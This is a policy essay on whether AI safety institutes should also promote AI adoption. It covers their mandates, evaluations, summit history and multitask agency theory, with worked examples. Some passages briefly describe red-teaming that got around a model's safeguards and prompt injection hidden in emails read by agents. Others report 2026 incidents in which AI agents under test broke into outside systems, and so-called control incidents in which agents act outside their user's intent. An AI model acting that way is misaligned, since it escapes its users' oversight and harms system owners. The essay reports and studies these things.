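# Should AI safety institutes also promote AI adoption? Arguments, evidence and existing mandates

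## What AI safety institutes do and what support for adoption could mean

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks, usually without any power to regulate the companies that build them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Japan, Singapore, Canada and others followed, and some of these bodies have since replaced "safety" in their names with "security" or "standards". An institute's mandate is the set of tasks it receives by law, ministerial decision or founding document. Several governments have widened this mandate to include helping the domestic AI industry compete or supporting adoption, meaning the uptake of AI by firms, public bodies and individuals. Supporters expect the safety work and the new tasks to help each other, while critics expect the new tasks to take staff, attention and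 independence away from the safety work.

### Functions, powers and access

Two accounts of the institutes' work together identify four functions: evaluation, research, guidance and international exchange. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) summarises a comparison by the policy researchers Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest, who found that the early institutes had research, standards and cooperation in common. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, lists evaluation, basic research and the exchange of information.

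An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, by Kore and Dhawan, describes the common forms. Testers run automated sets of tasks, attack a system to see whether it will produce harmful output (red-teaming), and measure the difference between what a person can do with the system and without it (uplift). They also test agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. The UK institute does not declare any system safe on the basis of such tests. Kore and Dhawan also report a warning from researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that developers can game a test by training on its questions, and that a small change to a product can alter its behaviour enough to make an earlier result irrelevant. Both weaknesses matter more when outsiders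 use the results to choose products.

Much of the institutes' research aims to improve tests, and the UK institute has released its testing software for anyone to use. Countries also draw on each other's guidance. For example, Japan modelled its AI guidelines partly on a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency that houses the US institute.

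Few of these bodies can compel anyone to do anything. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) contrasts the UK institute, which has no regulatory powers, with the European Union's AI Office, which serves as the EU's safety institute and also enforces its AI Act. The AI Office can request information from developers and penalise them. Elsewhere, an institute can examine the internals of an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

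In the United States, developers give that consent through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in May 2026. The agreements cover tests before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may also supply versions with weakened or removed safeguards, so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. The terms can change with politics. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that the institute renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. An institute that relies on voluntary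 agreements needs good relations with the companies it tests, and Iyer notes the resulting fear of capture, in which a public body serves the industry it should check. This fear predates most of the adoption work, and an institute that only ran tests would still face it.

International exchange runs mainly through a network. Ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and that November institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US launched the network in San Francisco. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) lists four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The statement put risk first, though the members already claimed a role in "guiding the responsible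 development and deployment of AI systems". In December 2025 the same ten members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, described public trust in the technology as "vital to AI adoption".

### Five activities called support for adoption

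The word "adoption" on a project tells a reader little about the work inside it. One consortium in NIST's list of AI news has "AI innovation and adoption" as its focus, yet all six of its task groups deal with measurement and evaluation. At least five different activities go by the name of supporting adoption:

1. publishing test results that users can rely on
2. writing guidance and standards
3. helping public bodies or firms deploy AI
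4. helping scientists use AI
5. industry promotion, meaning work that advances the commercial interests of AI developers

Publishing test results is the form of adoption support closest to risk testing, because an institute can often use the same tests for both. In May 2026 the US institute published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. According to DeepSeek's own figures, the model performed about as well as American models released two months earlier. The institute chose nine benchmarks in advance, two of them non-public, and found that the model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

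NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) combined the benchmarks into one score using item response theory, a method taken from the marking of school exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which equals one half when ability matches difficulty and approaches one as ability rises above it. Every 200 points on the score's scale triple the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. The evaluation also compared costs. Depending on the benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro was between 53% cheaper and 41% more expensive than the nearest American equivalent. These results are more useful to buyers than to people worried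 about catastrophic misuse, since only one of the nine benchmarks, on cybersecurity, directly tests a dangerous skill.

Writing guidance on how to test is a small step away from testing itself. In 2026 the international network finished its first best-practice document, which explains how to define the aim of an evaluation and choose benchmarks for it, keep settings and scoring comparable, draw out a model's full ability, and log and debug the runs. It is written for third-party evaluators, meaning outside testers. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes their role as crucial in "promoting trusted adoption of AI". Institutes base such advice on their own experience. Technical standards can also have a commercial purpose. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, titled with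 the US institute's current name, lists among the institute's tasks working with NIST staff to secure "U.S. dominance of international SI standards". SI is the US government's new term for AI. Such standards work is closer to industry promotion than to testing.

Helping with deployment uses the methods of risk testing to answer a different question. In March 2026 the US institute signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the rest of the federal government and runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and adopt AI systems. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the institute helps develop ways to measure AI systems' performance, security and functionality in everyday office work. They also plan guidelines for checks before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards. Security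 matters to risk testers too, but whether a system does a benefits office's paperwork well enough to be worth buying matters little to them, if at all, and answering that question can take up as much time as a team has.

Supporting scientific use of AI is further from a safety institute's purpose. NIST (2026) announced in August that it had joined the Genesis Mission, which, according to the White House site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, unites 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and the Energy Department's laboratories to apply AI to scientific problems. NIST is carrying out its part through its centres for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure, not through its safety institute. Still, supporting scientific use overlaps with risk testing in that both can involve measuring uplift. A trial of how much a model helps a trained biologist in the laboratory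 has much the same design as one of how much it helps an amateur with a pathogen. The US institute is accepting public comments until February 2027 on a draft about how to run uplift evaluations.

Industry promotion is furthest from testing. The US institute's tasks include representing American interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This work requires no evaluation, and it benefits the developers whose models the institute tests, among others. In practice, though, testing can also promote industry. The same task list includes assessing foreign AI systems and the state of international competition, so a report that places a Chinese model eight months behind informs buyers and also gives American companies a selling point.

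### From risk to opportunity, and partly back

The G7 documents of 2016 to 2018 focused mainly on growth and other benefits of AI, according to *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025). Governments grew more worried about AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A year later, the UK held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where companies committed to independent testing of their latest models and the idea of a safety institute gained support. Also in 2023, the G7 produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers that included tests for biological threats. The Seoul summit in May 2024 continued this focus on safety.

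The shift came at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Economic opportunity dominated the meeting, which closed with AI investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The US and the UK refused to sign its statement, and the American vice president, JD Vance, criticised "hand-wringing about safety". Soon afterwards the UK institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, and the US institute dropped the word a few months later. In June 2025 the G7 leaders, meeting in Alberta, issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity, which according to Kraus does not contain the word "safety". They promised to speed up adoption, to meet AI's demand for energy and, in an annex, to help small and medium-sized businesses start using the technology. They worried mainly about strain on power grids and being left behind, and did not mention deepfake fraud or AI-assisted biological threats. India,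 the next host, called its February 2026 summit in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit.

Kraus attributes much of the change, but not all of it, to the Trump administration. France joined Germany and Italy in opposing EU rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, a year before Trump's re-election, when the country had high hopes for its start-up Mistral. Competition with China, lobbying and growing evidence that AI was profitable and useful also contributed. But communiqués are weak evidence of institutes' daily work. Kraus lists joint testing by several institutes and new bilateral agreements among the risk work that continued through 2025, though he considers such examples increasingly the exception.

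In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test at several developers broke into outside computer systems. The incidents brought risk back to the top of the American agenda, but promotion stayed on it. On 29 September President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use. The change came "amid calls to rein in" AI's development, according to Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). The same day, the White House presented an accord with industry, and the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A new task force is to carry out the accord with six leading developers. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task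 force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the companies may be allowed to set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards, which could take over some of the guidance work that institutes now do.

In October the institute itself took on more risk work, joining the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and others in publishing ten practices for handling "control incidents". These are defined in NSA (2026) as significant real-world actions by AI agents outside the user's intent, such as moving sensitive data or breaking into a system. The guidance focuses on incidents during training and testing. None of the publishers had to give up another task to do this, and the US institute still has orders both to test American models for dangerous capabilities and to defend American technology against foreign rules.

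A government can want its institute to publish test results but not to lobby against foreign laws, and it can assign the work of helping scientists to another agency. Whether each of the five activities grouped under "adoption" belongs in the same body as safety testing should therefore be considered separately.

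## Arguments for giving safety institutes an adoption role

People who favour a combined mandate, which covers both safety work and support for the use or growth of AI, rely on five arguments. These concern public trust, shared skills, the benefits lost by leaving AI unused, the institutes' political survival and the use of AI for defence. Most of the arguments support publishing test results or writing guidance. They offer less support for helping firms deploy AI, and very little for promoting the industry.

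### Trust

The argument from trust dates from the US institute's first months. The institute published its strategic vision on 21 May 2024, and three weeks later its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, presented its mission and plans to a NIST advisory committee. Her slides, published by NIST (2024), put the institute's belief in one sentence: "Safety breeds trust, trust provides confidence in adoption, and adoption accelerates innovation." Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

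1. Safety work gives people reason to trust AI systems.
2. People and firms use more AI when they trust it.
3. Wider use speeds up innovation.
4. Therefore, an institute that does its safety work well also promotes adoption and innovation.

This reasoning gives the institute no new task. The mission on Kelly's slides included "adoption" of the science of AI safety, not of AI itself. Kelly repeated the reasoning in a July 2024 interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to the transcript, CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), she treated the application and adoption of AI as a separate part of President Biden's AI policy, in which existing regulators already had powers over matters such as lending and hiring. Her institute concentrated on the most advanced underlying models.

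Governments later made this expected side effect a goal. When Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, the government promised in the press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake across the economy". A year later the US institute launched a standards programme for AI agents, and NIST warned in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* of "stunted adoption" if people lacked confidence in agents' reliability.

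*A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* (2025), from the think tank Brookings, makes a fuller case. It argues that Congress should make the US institute permanent, as a place where developers can voluntarily bring their models for testing. It cites as a precedent NIST's face recognition testing, which since 2017 has ranked algorithms that developers choose to submit by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds. Buyers use the rankings to compare products. Brookings expects the same service for general-purpose models to help the industry, because companies that rush out untrustworthy models scare customers away. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that buyers need independent certification rather than developers' own assurances, because a company can scale back its internal safety work without outsiders noticing.

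This argument supports publishing test results, along with the guidance and standards that make them comparable. The main objection is that trust is only worth having if the system deserves it. In *AI Governance and (Dis)Trust*, the political scientists Busuioc and Maggetti warn that trying to maximise citizens' trust regardless of how well systems perform risks producing "manufactured trust", and they defend some healthy scepticism. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) recommends aiming for calibrated trust, meaning confidence that matches what a system can and cannot do.

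By that standard, good testing should sometimes reduce adoption. In November 2024 the US institute reported that its testers had got around the safeguards of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with publicly known methods. An institute that had to show rising adoption would have reason to play down such a finding.

Distrust can also have causes that testing doesn't address. Kendall (2026), the British technology secretary, said in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* that people would be far more reluctant to adopt AI if the government ignored their fears about jobs, and that only one in ten young people believe society will share the benefits fairly. An evaluation showing that a model is reliable might increase the fear of losing a job to it. Brookings offers no data on how much testing raises uptake.

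### Shared skill

The people and tools that measure an AI system's dangers can also measure its usefulness and reliability. Such people are scarce and governments struggle to hire them, so it seems a government should use its existing team for both purposes instead of building a second one.

*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, describes the US safety institute as the government's densest concentration of AI talent and proposes that it act as a "technical strike team" for federal agencies and developers. Hiring a second team with the same skills would be hard because most federal technical staff can earn at most $195,200 a year, while the median software engineer at an AI company earns over $500,000.

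Security tests for AI agents serve both safety and adoption. An agent that reads a user's email may obey a malicious instruction hidden in a message. To study this, the US institute built a replica of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic files, according to its presentation in NIST (2026). The results can help both security officials worried about stolen data and agencies deciding whether to let an agent handle their correspondence. The America First Policy Institute reports that some federal agencies have delayed or abandoned agent projects because they lacked clear security guidance. Stevie Bergman, who leads the US institute's applied systems team, said in GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026) that adopters need to be able to tell "which is best for my use cases".

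The argument therefore supports publishing results, writing guidance and helping with deployment. It also gives some support to scientific use, since uplift trials can serve both purposes.

However, people with the same skills may still have to run different tests. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* (Keller, Steed and Bergman) lists how to distinguish worst-case performance from average-case reliability among the field's open questions. Suppose a model's safeguards fail on one harmful request in a thousand. An office manager might be satisfied with 99.9% reliability, but an attacker who tries a thousand times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), if the attempts are independent. Real attackers also learn from failure. The US institute found that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt, and it built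 a system that searches automatically for stronger attacks. This work provides little evidence about whether a model can do routine tasks correctly, such as filling in forms.

A shortage of staff is also a reason not to add tasks. The US institute had only 20 to 30 full-time employees when the America First Policy Institute described it as having "more missions than people". Employees who work on barriers to AI in hospitals have less time for biological threats. One solution is to add capacity. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new laboratory to help the Commerce Department with duties ranging from evaluating models to promoting exports.

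Britain has divided the work instead. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told Parliament in a statement about the institute's new name that his department handled safe adoption through its work on AI assurance, meaning evidence from testing, audit or certification that a system meets a stated requirement. The institute's team continued to work on serious risks. This suggests that a government can support adoption without using its safety testers, though it may need to pay for some of the same expertise twice.

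It is also unclear how much adopters use the testers' work. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* found that the US institute had published several evaluations, but that the public record did not yet show how agencies used them in procurement or other decisions.

### Cost of delay

If AI can improve health, raise incomes and add to knowledge, then people miss out on those benefits when it goes unused. A safety institute that considers only risks will overlook this loss and recommend too much caution. Its mandate should therefore include the benefits of AI.

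Suppose that holding back a system for *t* months lowers the probability of a harm of size *H* by Δ*p*, and that people lose benefits worth *b* each month. The delay is worthwhile only if Δ*p* × *H* is greater than *b* × *t*. A body that treats *b* as zero will approve any delay that reduces the risk at all.

In her June 2026 speech, Kendall argued that the countries that gain most from a general-purpose technology are those that adopt it "the broadest and the deepest", not only those that invent it. She wants Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country. She also argued that pausing AI would leave others to exploit it according to their own interests and values. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, suggests that a US strategy could pick the ten sectors with the most to gain from AI, make agencies responsible for them and set adoption targets. Agencies that missed their targets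 would have to explain why to Congress every year.

These arguments support helping firms, public bodies and scientists use AI, but not necessarily having a safety institute do it. Kendall announced an initial adoption package of more than £200 million, which increases funding to £100 million for a scheme that matches British companies with British AI. She did not give the job to the AI Security Institute, and her government supports trust in AI tools partly through an £11 million fund for the assurance industry.

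More importantly, most safety institutes have no power to delay a release, and their tests need not delay one. OpenAI released the full version of its o1 model on 5 December 2024, and the US institute published its "pre-deployment" evaluation 13 days later. An institute's warnings could still lead a company to wait or a minister to act, so the benefits of AI are relevant to its work. But the argument applies much more strongly to a regulator, such as the EU's AI Office, than to a body that only tests and advises.

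Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that some safety policies would reduce risk without meaningfully affecting innovation, and they recommend avoiding overregulation in the short term. Adoption can also be wasteful. IPPR's *Acceleration is not a strategy* (2026) calls on governments to steer AI towards public value. An adoption target does not guarantee that value, since one based on the number of users would count users of a useless system the same as users of a useful one.

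An institute could take account of AI's benefits by measuring them, without promoting adoption. America's AI Action Plan asks NIST to convene projects that measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks in areas such as healthcare and agriculture. A trial that found no gain would also be useful. The value of AI for research, where the potential gains in knowledge are largest, needs separate evidence.

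### Political survival

An institute without statutory protection depends on ministers for funding and on companies for access to their models. Governments are more willing to fund bodies that contribute to growth, and companies are more willing to cooperate with bodies that help them. On this view, taking on adoption work is a way to sustain the safety work.

The US institute's finances help explain the worry. The America First Policy Institute calculated that the US institute had received only $30 million since its founding, compared with $36 million for Canada's institute, $39 million for Singapore's and over $330 million for Britain's. It had no regular annual appropriation. The think tank recommends $50–100 million a year and a legal mandate, partly to protect the institute from political turnover. Brookings also wants permanent authorisation, and in March 2025 it presented the institute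 to the new administration as key to American leadership in AI.

Safety advocates outside government have adopted similar language. In Tech Brew (2025), Varun Krovi of the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund backed chip export controls and federal support for domestic chip production as ways to improve AI safety. He called these measures and the administration's commitment to innovation "two sides of the same coin".

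This argument can support any of the five activities that pleases a government or the developers, including industry promotion, but only if the extra work protects the safety work. That is doubtful for three reasons.

- Britain's institute has by far the most money of the four, yet ministers kept it on serious risks and placed most adoption work elsewhere. They did say that its work would drive the uptake of AI, so a promise of economic benefits may have helped. The promise did not require new duties, and Kyle said at the renaming that the institute's work would not change.
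- OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute access in August 2024, when it still described its mission as advancing the science of AI safety. Developers may cooperate more readily with a body that also defends their interests, but they did not require it. A duty to help those companies would also add to the fear of capture that Iyer describes.
- An institute can survive while its purpose changes. In March 2026 NIST's presentation listed five focus areas for the US institute, beginning with "the diffusion and adoption of AI throughout the U.S. economy". None of the five mentioned dangerous capabilities in American models. The institute did continue to test for them, since the same presentation described work with other agencies on cyber, chemical and biological risks.

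Cross-party support may not last either if an institute becomes too closely identified with one government's programme. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to bar the US institute from work on diversity, equity and inclusion while directing it to combat "harmful foreign regulations". A later administration could see the institute as an opponent's project. Brookings' proposal for a body of nonpartisan technical experts would protect better against this, and it does not depend on industry promotion.

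### Defence

Some uses of AI reduce risk directly. If a model helps a company find and fix flaws in its software before criminals exploit them, the company and its customers are safer. A safety institute exists to reduce risk, so helping defenders adopt such tools is part of its job.

This is the only one of the five arguments in which adoption is itself safety work. It supports publishing tests of defensive tools, writing guidance for defenders and helping them deploy AI. NIST's planned cybersecurity profile for AI reflects the same reasoning, since it covers using AI to detect threats and respond to incidents, as well as securing AI systems and blocking attacks that use AI. Britain's security minister called on AI companies to work with the government on cyber and AI in a "generational endeavour" (Jarvis, 2026, *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*).

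However, a tool that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. NIST's profile lists AI-powered attacks on previously unknown flaws among the new threats. Defenders benefit only after they write and install a fix, while an attacker needs just one system that is still vulnerable. Giving everyone a capable model could therefore increase risk even if most users are honest.

The argument is stronger for selective adoption, in which trusted defenders get access first and receive help with repairs. Institutes can contribute by measuring what models can do, as the American and British institutes did in a preliminary joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. National cybersecurity agencies may be better placed to help with the repairs.

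The argument also does not extend to adoption in general. NIST is designing pilot projects in cybersecurity and manufacturing together, with the aim of "impactful AI adoption and substantial productivity increases". Higher productivity in manufacturing may be valuable, but it does not reduce the risks from AI.

### Why a case for testing is not a case for industry promotion

American proposals often combine testing with promotion. The agent standards initiative is meant to build public trust in AI agents while "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". The America First Policy Institute wants one body to evaluate models, provide technical support for an AI export programme and act as a "front door" for companies seeking government help, such as with deregulation. It also wants that body to use its measurement work against foreign rules such as the EU's AI Act.

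The argument from trust supports only the evaluations. Opposing a foreign law does not help a buyer judge whether a product works, and promotion can make the evaluations less informative. Suppose half of all products are reliable, and an independent tester approves 90% of the reliable ones and 10% of the unreliable ones. A buyer can then be 90% confident in an approved product. If pressure to help the industry leads the tester to approve 60% of the unreliable products, the buyer can be only 60% confident. These numbers are hypothetical, but approving more unreliable products always makes an approval weaker evidence of reliability. Buyers who suspect such pressure have reason to discount the results, even if the tester is honest.

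An institute's staff may be the right people to explain that a test required by a foreign law fails to measure what it should. Their expertise is a reason to let them give evidence, including evidence that a foreign rule is sound, but not a reason to give them a duty to oppose foreign rules.

A case for industry promotion must also assume that domestic developers' success serves the public, that the foreign rules in question do more harm than good, and that the body testing the developers should also represent their interests. Brookings shares the goal of American leadership in AI but would have the agency dedicate itself to evaluating models and how well they control specific risks to national security and public safety.

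## How a second goal can weaken safety work: the theory of agencies with several tasks

The main theoretical objection to a combined mandate is that it causes dilution, meaning that safety work loses staff, money, attention or independence because the body has other goals. Dilution can happen whenever the two tasks compete for the same people's time and one produces results that are easier to see, even if nobody is corrupt and the director cares about both goals.

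### Rewards and measurement

The standard model of this problem comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991). In the model, an employer gives a worker several tasks but can't observe how the worker divides their effort among them. For example, teachers are supposed to teach basic skills, which standardised exams test, and encourage curiosity and creative thinking, which the exams don't measure. A bonus for exam results may make teachers work harder, but it also gives them a reason to neglect what isn't tested.

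Suppose the employer can measure task 1, with some error, but has no way to measure task 2. The best rate of reward for task 1 is then

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how much work on one task adds to the burden of doing more of the other. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the size of the measurement error. If the tasks compete for time, C₁₂ is positive and the employer should reduce the reward for task 1 to allow for the unmeasured work it displaces, which is worth B₂C₁₂/C₂₂. If doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should increase the reward.

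Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that it is sometimes best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus. In their example, a client can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not his attention to detail, and the job is worthless without attention to detail. They assume that people will do some work for a fixed wage and divide it between tasks as the client asks. A bonus for punctuality would make the contractor stop attending to detail, since time spent on it would earn nothing extra.

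An AI institute that supports adoption can report how many firms it advised or how many public bodies now use a tool. Its safety work is valuable mostly because it prevents harm, but if the institute warns a developer about a flaw and no disaster follows, nobody can be sure that the warning prevented one. The institute can count its evaluations, but if ministers judge its director by that count, the director might run many easy tests instead of a few difficult ones. A body that works only on safety has this problem too. Adoption figures are also flawed, since some firms would have started using AI without help, but ministers can still announce them as results.

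Governments rarely pay agency heads by results. However, the legal scholar Biber (2009) points out in *Too Many Things to Do* that politicians can reward or punish an agency through its budget, its powers, oversight hearings and the removal of its leaders. These incentives are cruder than a bonus, but they can still pull effort towards visible results.

An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by weakening the rewards for competing tasks. Since averted harm is so hard to reward, a government may do better to remove the competing tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly conclude that employers should restrict personal business during working hours most when they can't easily measure performance in the main job. They add that it can be right to ban a valuable activity if it takes too much of an employee's time. By the same reasoning, adoption work can be the wrong task for a safety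 institute even if it is worth doing.

The model also helps compare two of the arguments for a combined mandate. The formula includes how one task affects the burden of doing the other, but not how it affects the other's value to the employer. Shared skill can reduce the burden, because a team that has built a test for one purpose can reuse it for another. The argument from trust mainly concerns value, since it holds that safety work makes adoption more beneficial to society. That benefit gives a director no incentive unless ministers credit the institute for it.

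### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate for any real institute. A director divides 100 units of effort between adoption work *a* and safety work *s* in order to maximise

2√a + √s

The square roots mean that each additional unit of work earns less credit than the one before. The 2 means that adoption work earns twice as much credit as the same amount of safety work. The director shifts effort until the last unit earns the same credit on either task, which happens when 1/√a = 1/(2√s), or a = 4s. This gives a = 80 and s = 20.

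With a budget of 100 units, a body that worked only on safety would do 100 units of safety work. The combined body puts a fifth of its budget into safety, so it would need five times as much money to do the same amount. Extra money for the new task doesn't necessarily solve this problem. If the government doubled the budget to 200 units, the director would put only 40 into safety.

Supporters of a combined mandate could reply that some adoption work also improves safety. Suppose a quarter of it does, so that the director maximises

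2√a + √(s + 0.25a)

Moving one unit of effort from safety to adoption now reduces effective safety work by only three quarters of a unit. Even when a is almost 100, another unit adds about 0.1 to the first term and subtracts only about 0.075 from the second. The director therefore puts all effort into adoption, and effective safety work is 25. That is 5 more than before, but far below the 40 it would have reached if the director had kept the original split once the work overlapped. The body also stops all work that serves only safety, which could include testing whether a model helps people make a pathogen.

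A smaller overlap can reduce the total amount of effective safety work. If a tenth of adoption work counts as safety work, the director puts about 91 units into adoption and 9 into safety, and effective safety work falls from 20 to about 18. With the overlap, each unit moved from safety to adoption takes away less safety work, so the director moves more units.

These results depend on the director's rewards and freedom to move resources:

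| Assumptions | Adoption effort | Safety effort | Effective safety work |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adoption earns double credit, no overlap | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| A quarter of adoption work counts as safety work | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| Same overlap, equal credit for both goals | 76 | 24 | 43 |
| Same overlap, double credit for safety | 33 | 67 | 75 |
| Same overlap, adoption earns double credit, half the budget reserved for safety | 50 | 50 | 62.5 |
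| Adoption earns double credit, a quarter of safety work counts as adoption work | 67 | 33 | 33 |

The last row represents the argument from trust. If ministers treat good safety work as a contribution to adoption, the director does more safety work than in the original example, but still much less than the director of a safety-only body would.

Whether direct safety work disappears completely also depends on the use of square roots. With logarithms instead, the director facing a one-quarter overlap would keep about 11 units of direct safety work, and effective safety work would be 33, the same as without any overlap. The example also assumes that effort can move freely between tasks, but a specialist in biological weapons can't easily switch to advising hospitals on software. Existing teams might therefore survive for some time while new hiring favoured adoption.

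Doubling the credit for safety gives the best result in the table, but ministers can't easily give credit for preventing harm they can't see. They would have to reward something visible, such as the number of tests, which could distort the safety work. A protected budget is more practical, but it works only if the rules define safety work clearly enough that the director can't charge adoption projects to it.

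### Missions and careers

Biber argues that agencies tend to neglect a goal when its results are hard to measure and pursuing it interferes with goals that have more visible results. This can happen without capture, even if officials share the aims of the politicians who oversee them. The main case is the US Forest Service. Congress widened its duties in 1960 and 1976 beyond timber to goals such as wildlife and recreation, but the agency continued to judge its field staff partly by timber quotas, and it increased logging into the 1980s. When biologists warned in the 1970s that cutting old forests threatened the spotted owl, the agency was slow to collect information about the bird.

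This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of measurement. Members of Congress and the Reagan administration pressed for more logging, and timber sales funded part of the agency's budget, as Biber acknowledges. An AI institute could face a similar mix of pressures, since a government that wants growth can demand adoption, which is also easier to count than safety.

In principle, an agency could solve the problem by learning to measure the neglected goal. AI safety institutes specialise in measurement, so they may be better placed to do this than foresters were. They can measure whether a safeguard resists attack, for example, but estimating how many attacks it later prevented is much harder. An agency's staff may also have little interest in measuring a goal outside their profession. The Forest Service gave more weight to the environment in the late 1980s and the 1990s,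 partly because it had hired people from a wider range of backgrounds.

Officials' career prospects can also narrow an agency's work. *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993) considers officials who want to demonstrate their ability to future employers. If success at one task is enough to impress employers, officials do better to concentrate on it than to risk mediocre results in two. They have reason to pursue both only if employers expect success in both. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) found that multiple missions weaken officials' incentives. The problem is worse when outsiders don't know which mission an agency is pursuing, because they can't tell how much credit or blame officials deserve for its results.

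However, an institute might favour safety over adoption. Tirole quotes the political scientist James Q. Wilson's observation that agencies with a strong mission give only perfunctory attention to other tasks, as when diplomats take little interest in embassy security. Safety researchers who want the respect of other safety researchers might neglect the adoption work despite the incentive to raise adoption figures. That would protect safety, but the government would get little from the adoption part of the mandate. If the government responded by hiring specialists in business support, the institute's culture could change.

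### Capture, credibility and bad news

Capture makes dilution worse by giving an outside group influence over what the agency does or says. Tirole treats capture mainly as a problem of information. Officials know more than the politicians who depend on them, so an interest group can gain by persuading officials to hide information. The group has more influence when it benefits from silence than when it benefits from disclosure. In Tirole's example, a polluting project can go ahead only if an agency shows that it is profitable, so environmentalists gain if the agency hides favourable evidence. If the project would reduce pollution, they want the evidence published.

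AI developers can usually release a model without an institute's approval, so they benefit if the institute doesn't report a danger it finds. If they had to show that a model was safe before releasing it, an institute that withheld its findings could hurt them instead. Developers are also few and well organised, while the people a dangerous model might harm are numerous and mostly unaware of the tests.

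A combined mandate makes capture harder to detect, because an official who softens a report might be serving a company or sincerely balancing two official goals. The danger is greatest when the second goal is to promote the industry, since helping developers is then part of the job. It is smaller when an institute helps users such as hospitals choose a system, because they want to know about the flaws and could even come to support candid reporting.

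One remedy is to give officials less discretion. Tirole explains bureaucratic rules partly as a defence against the misuse of inside information. A safety institute could commit to publishing the result of every evaluation by a fixed date, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. This would prevent the institute from quietly suppressing results, but it could also force the institute to publish before a developer had fixed a serious flaw.

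Buyers may discount even honest findings from a body that also promotes AI, and withholding warnings does further damage. Suppose one model in five is dangerous, and an institute's tests correctly flag 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. If the institute publishes every warning, a tested model without a warning has a 5% chance of being dangerous. If it withholds half its warnings at random, the chance rises to 14%. In both cases, two thirds of the published warnings concern dangerous models. Withholding warnings in this example therefore weakens the reassurance that cautious adopters want from the absence of a warning.

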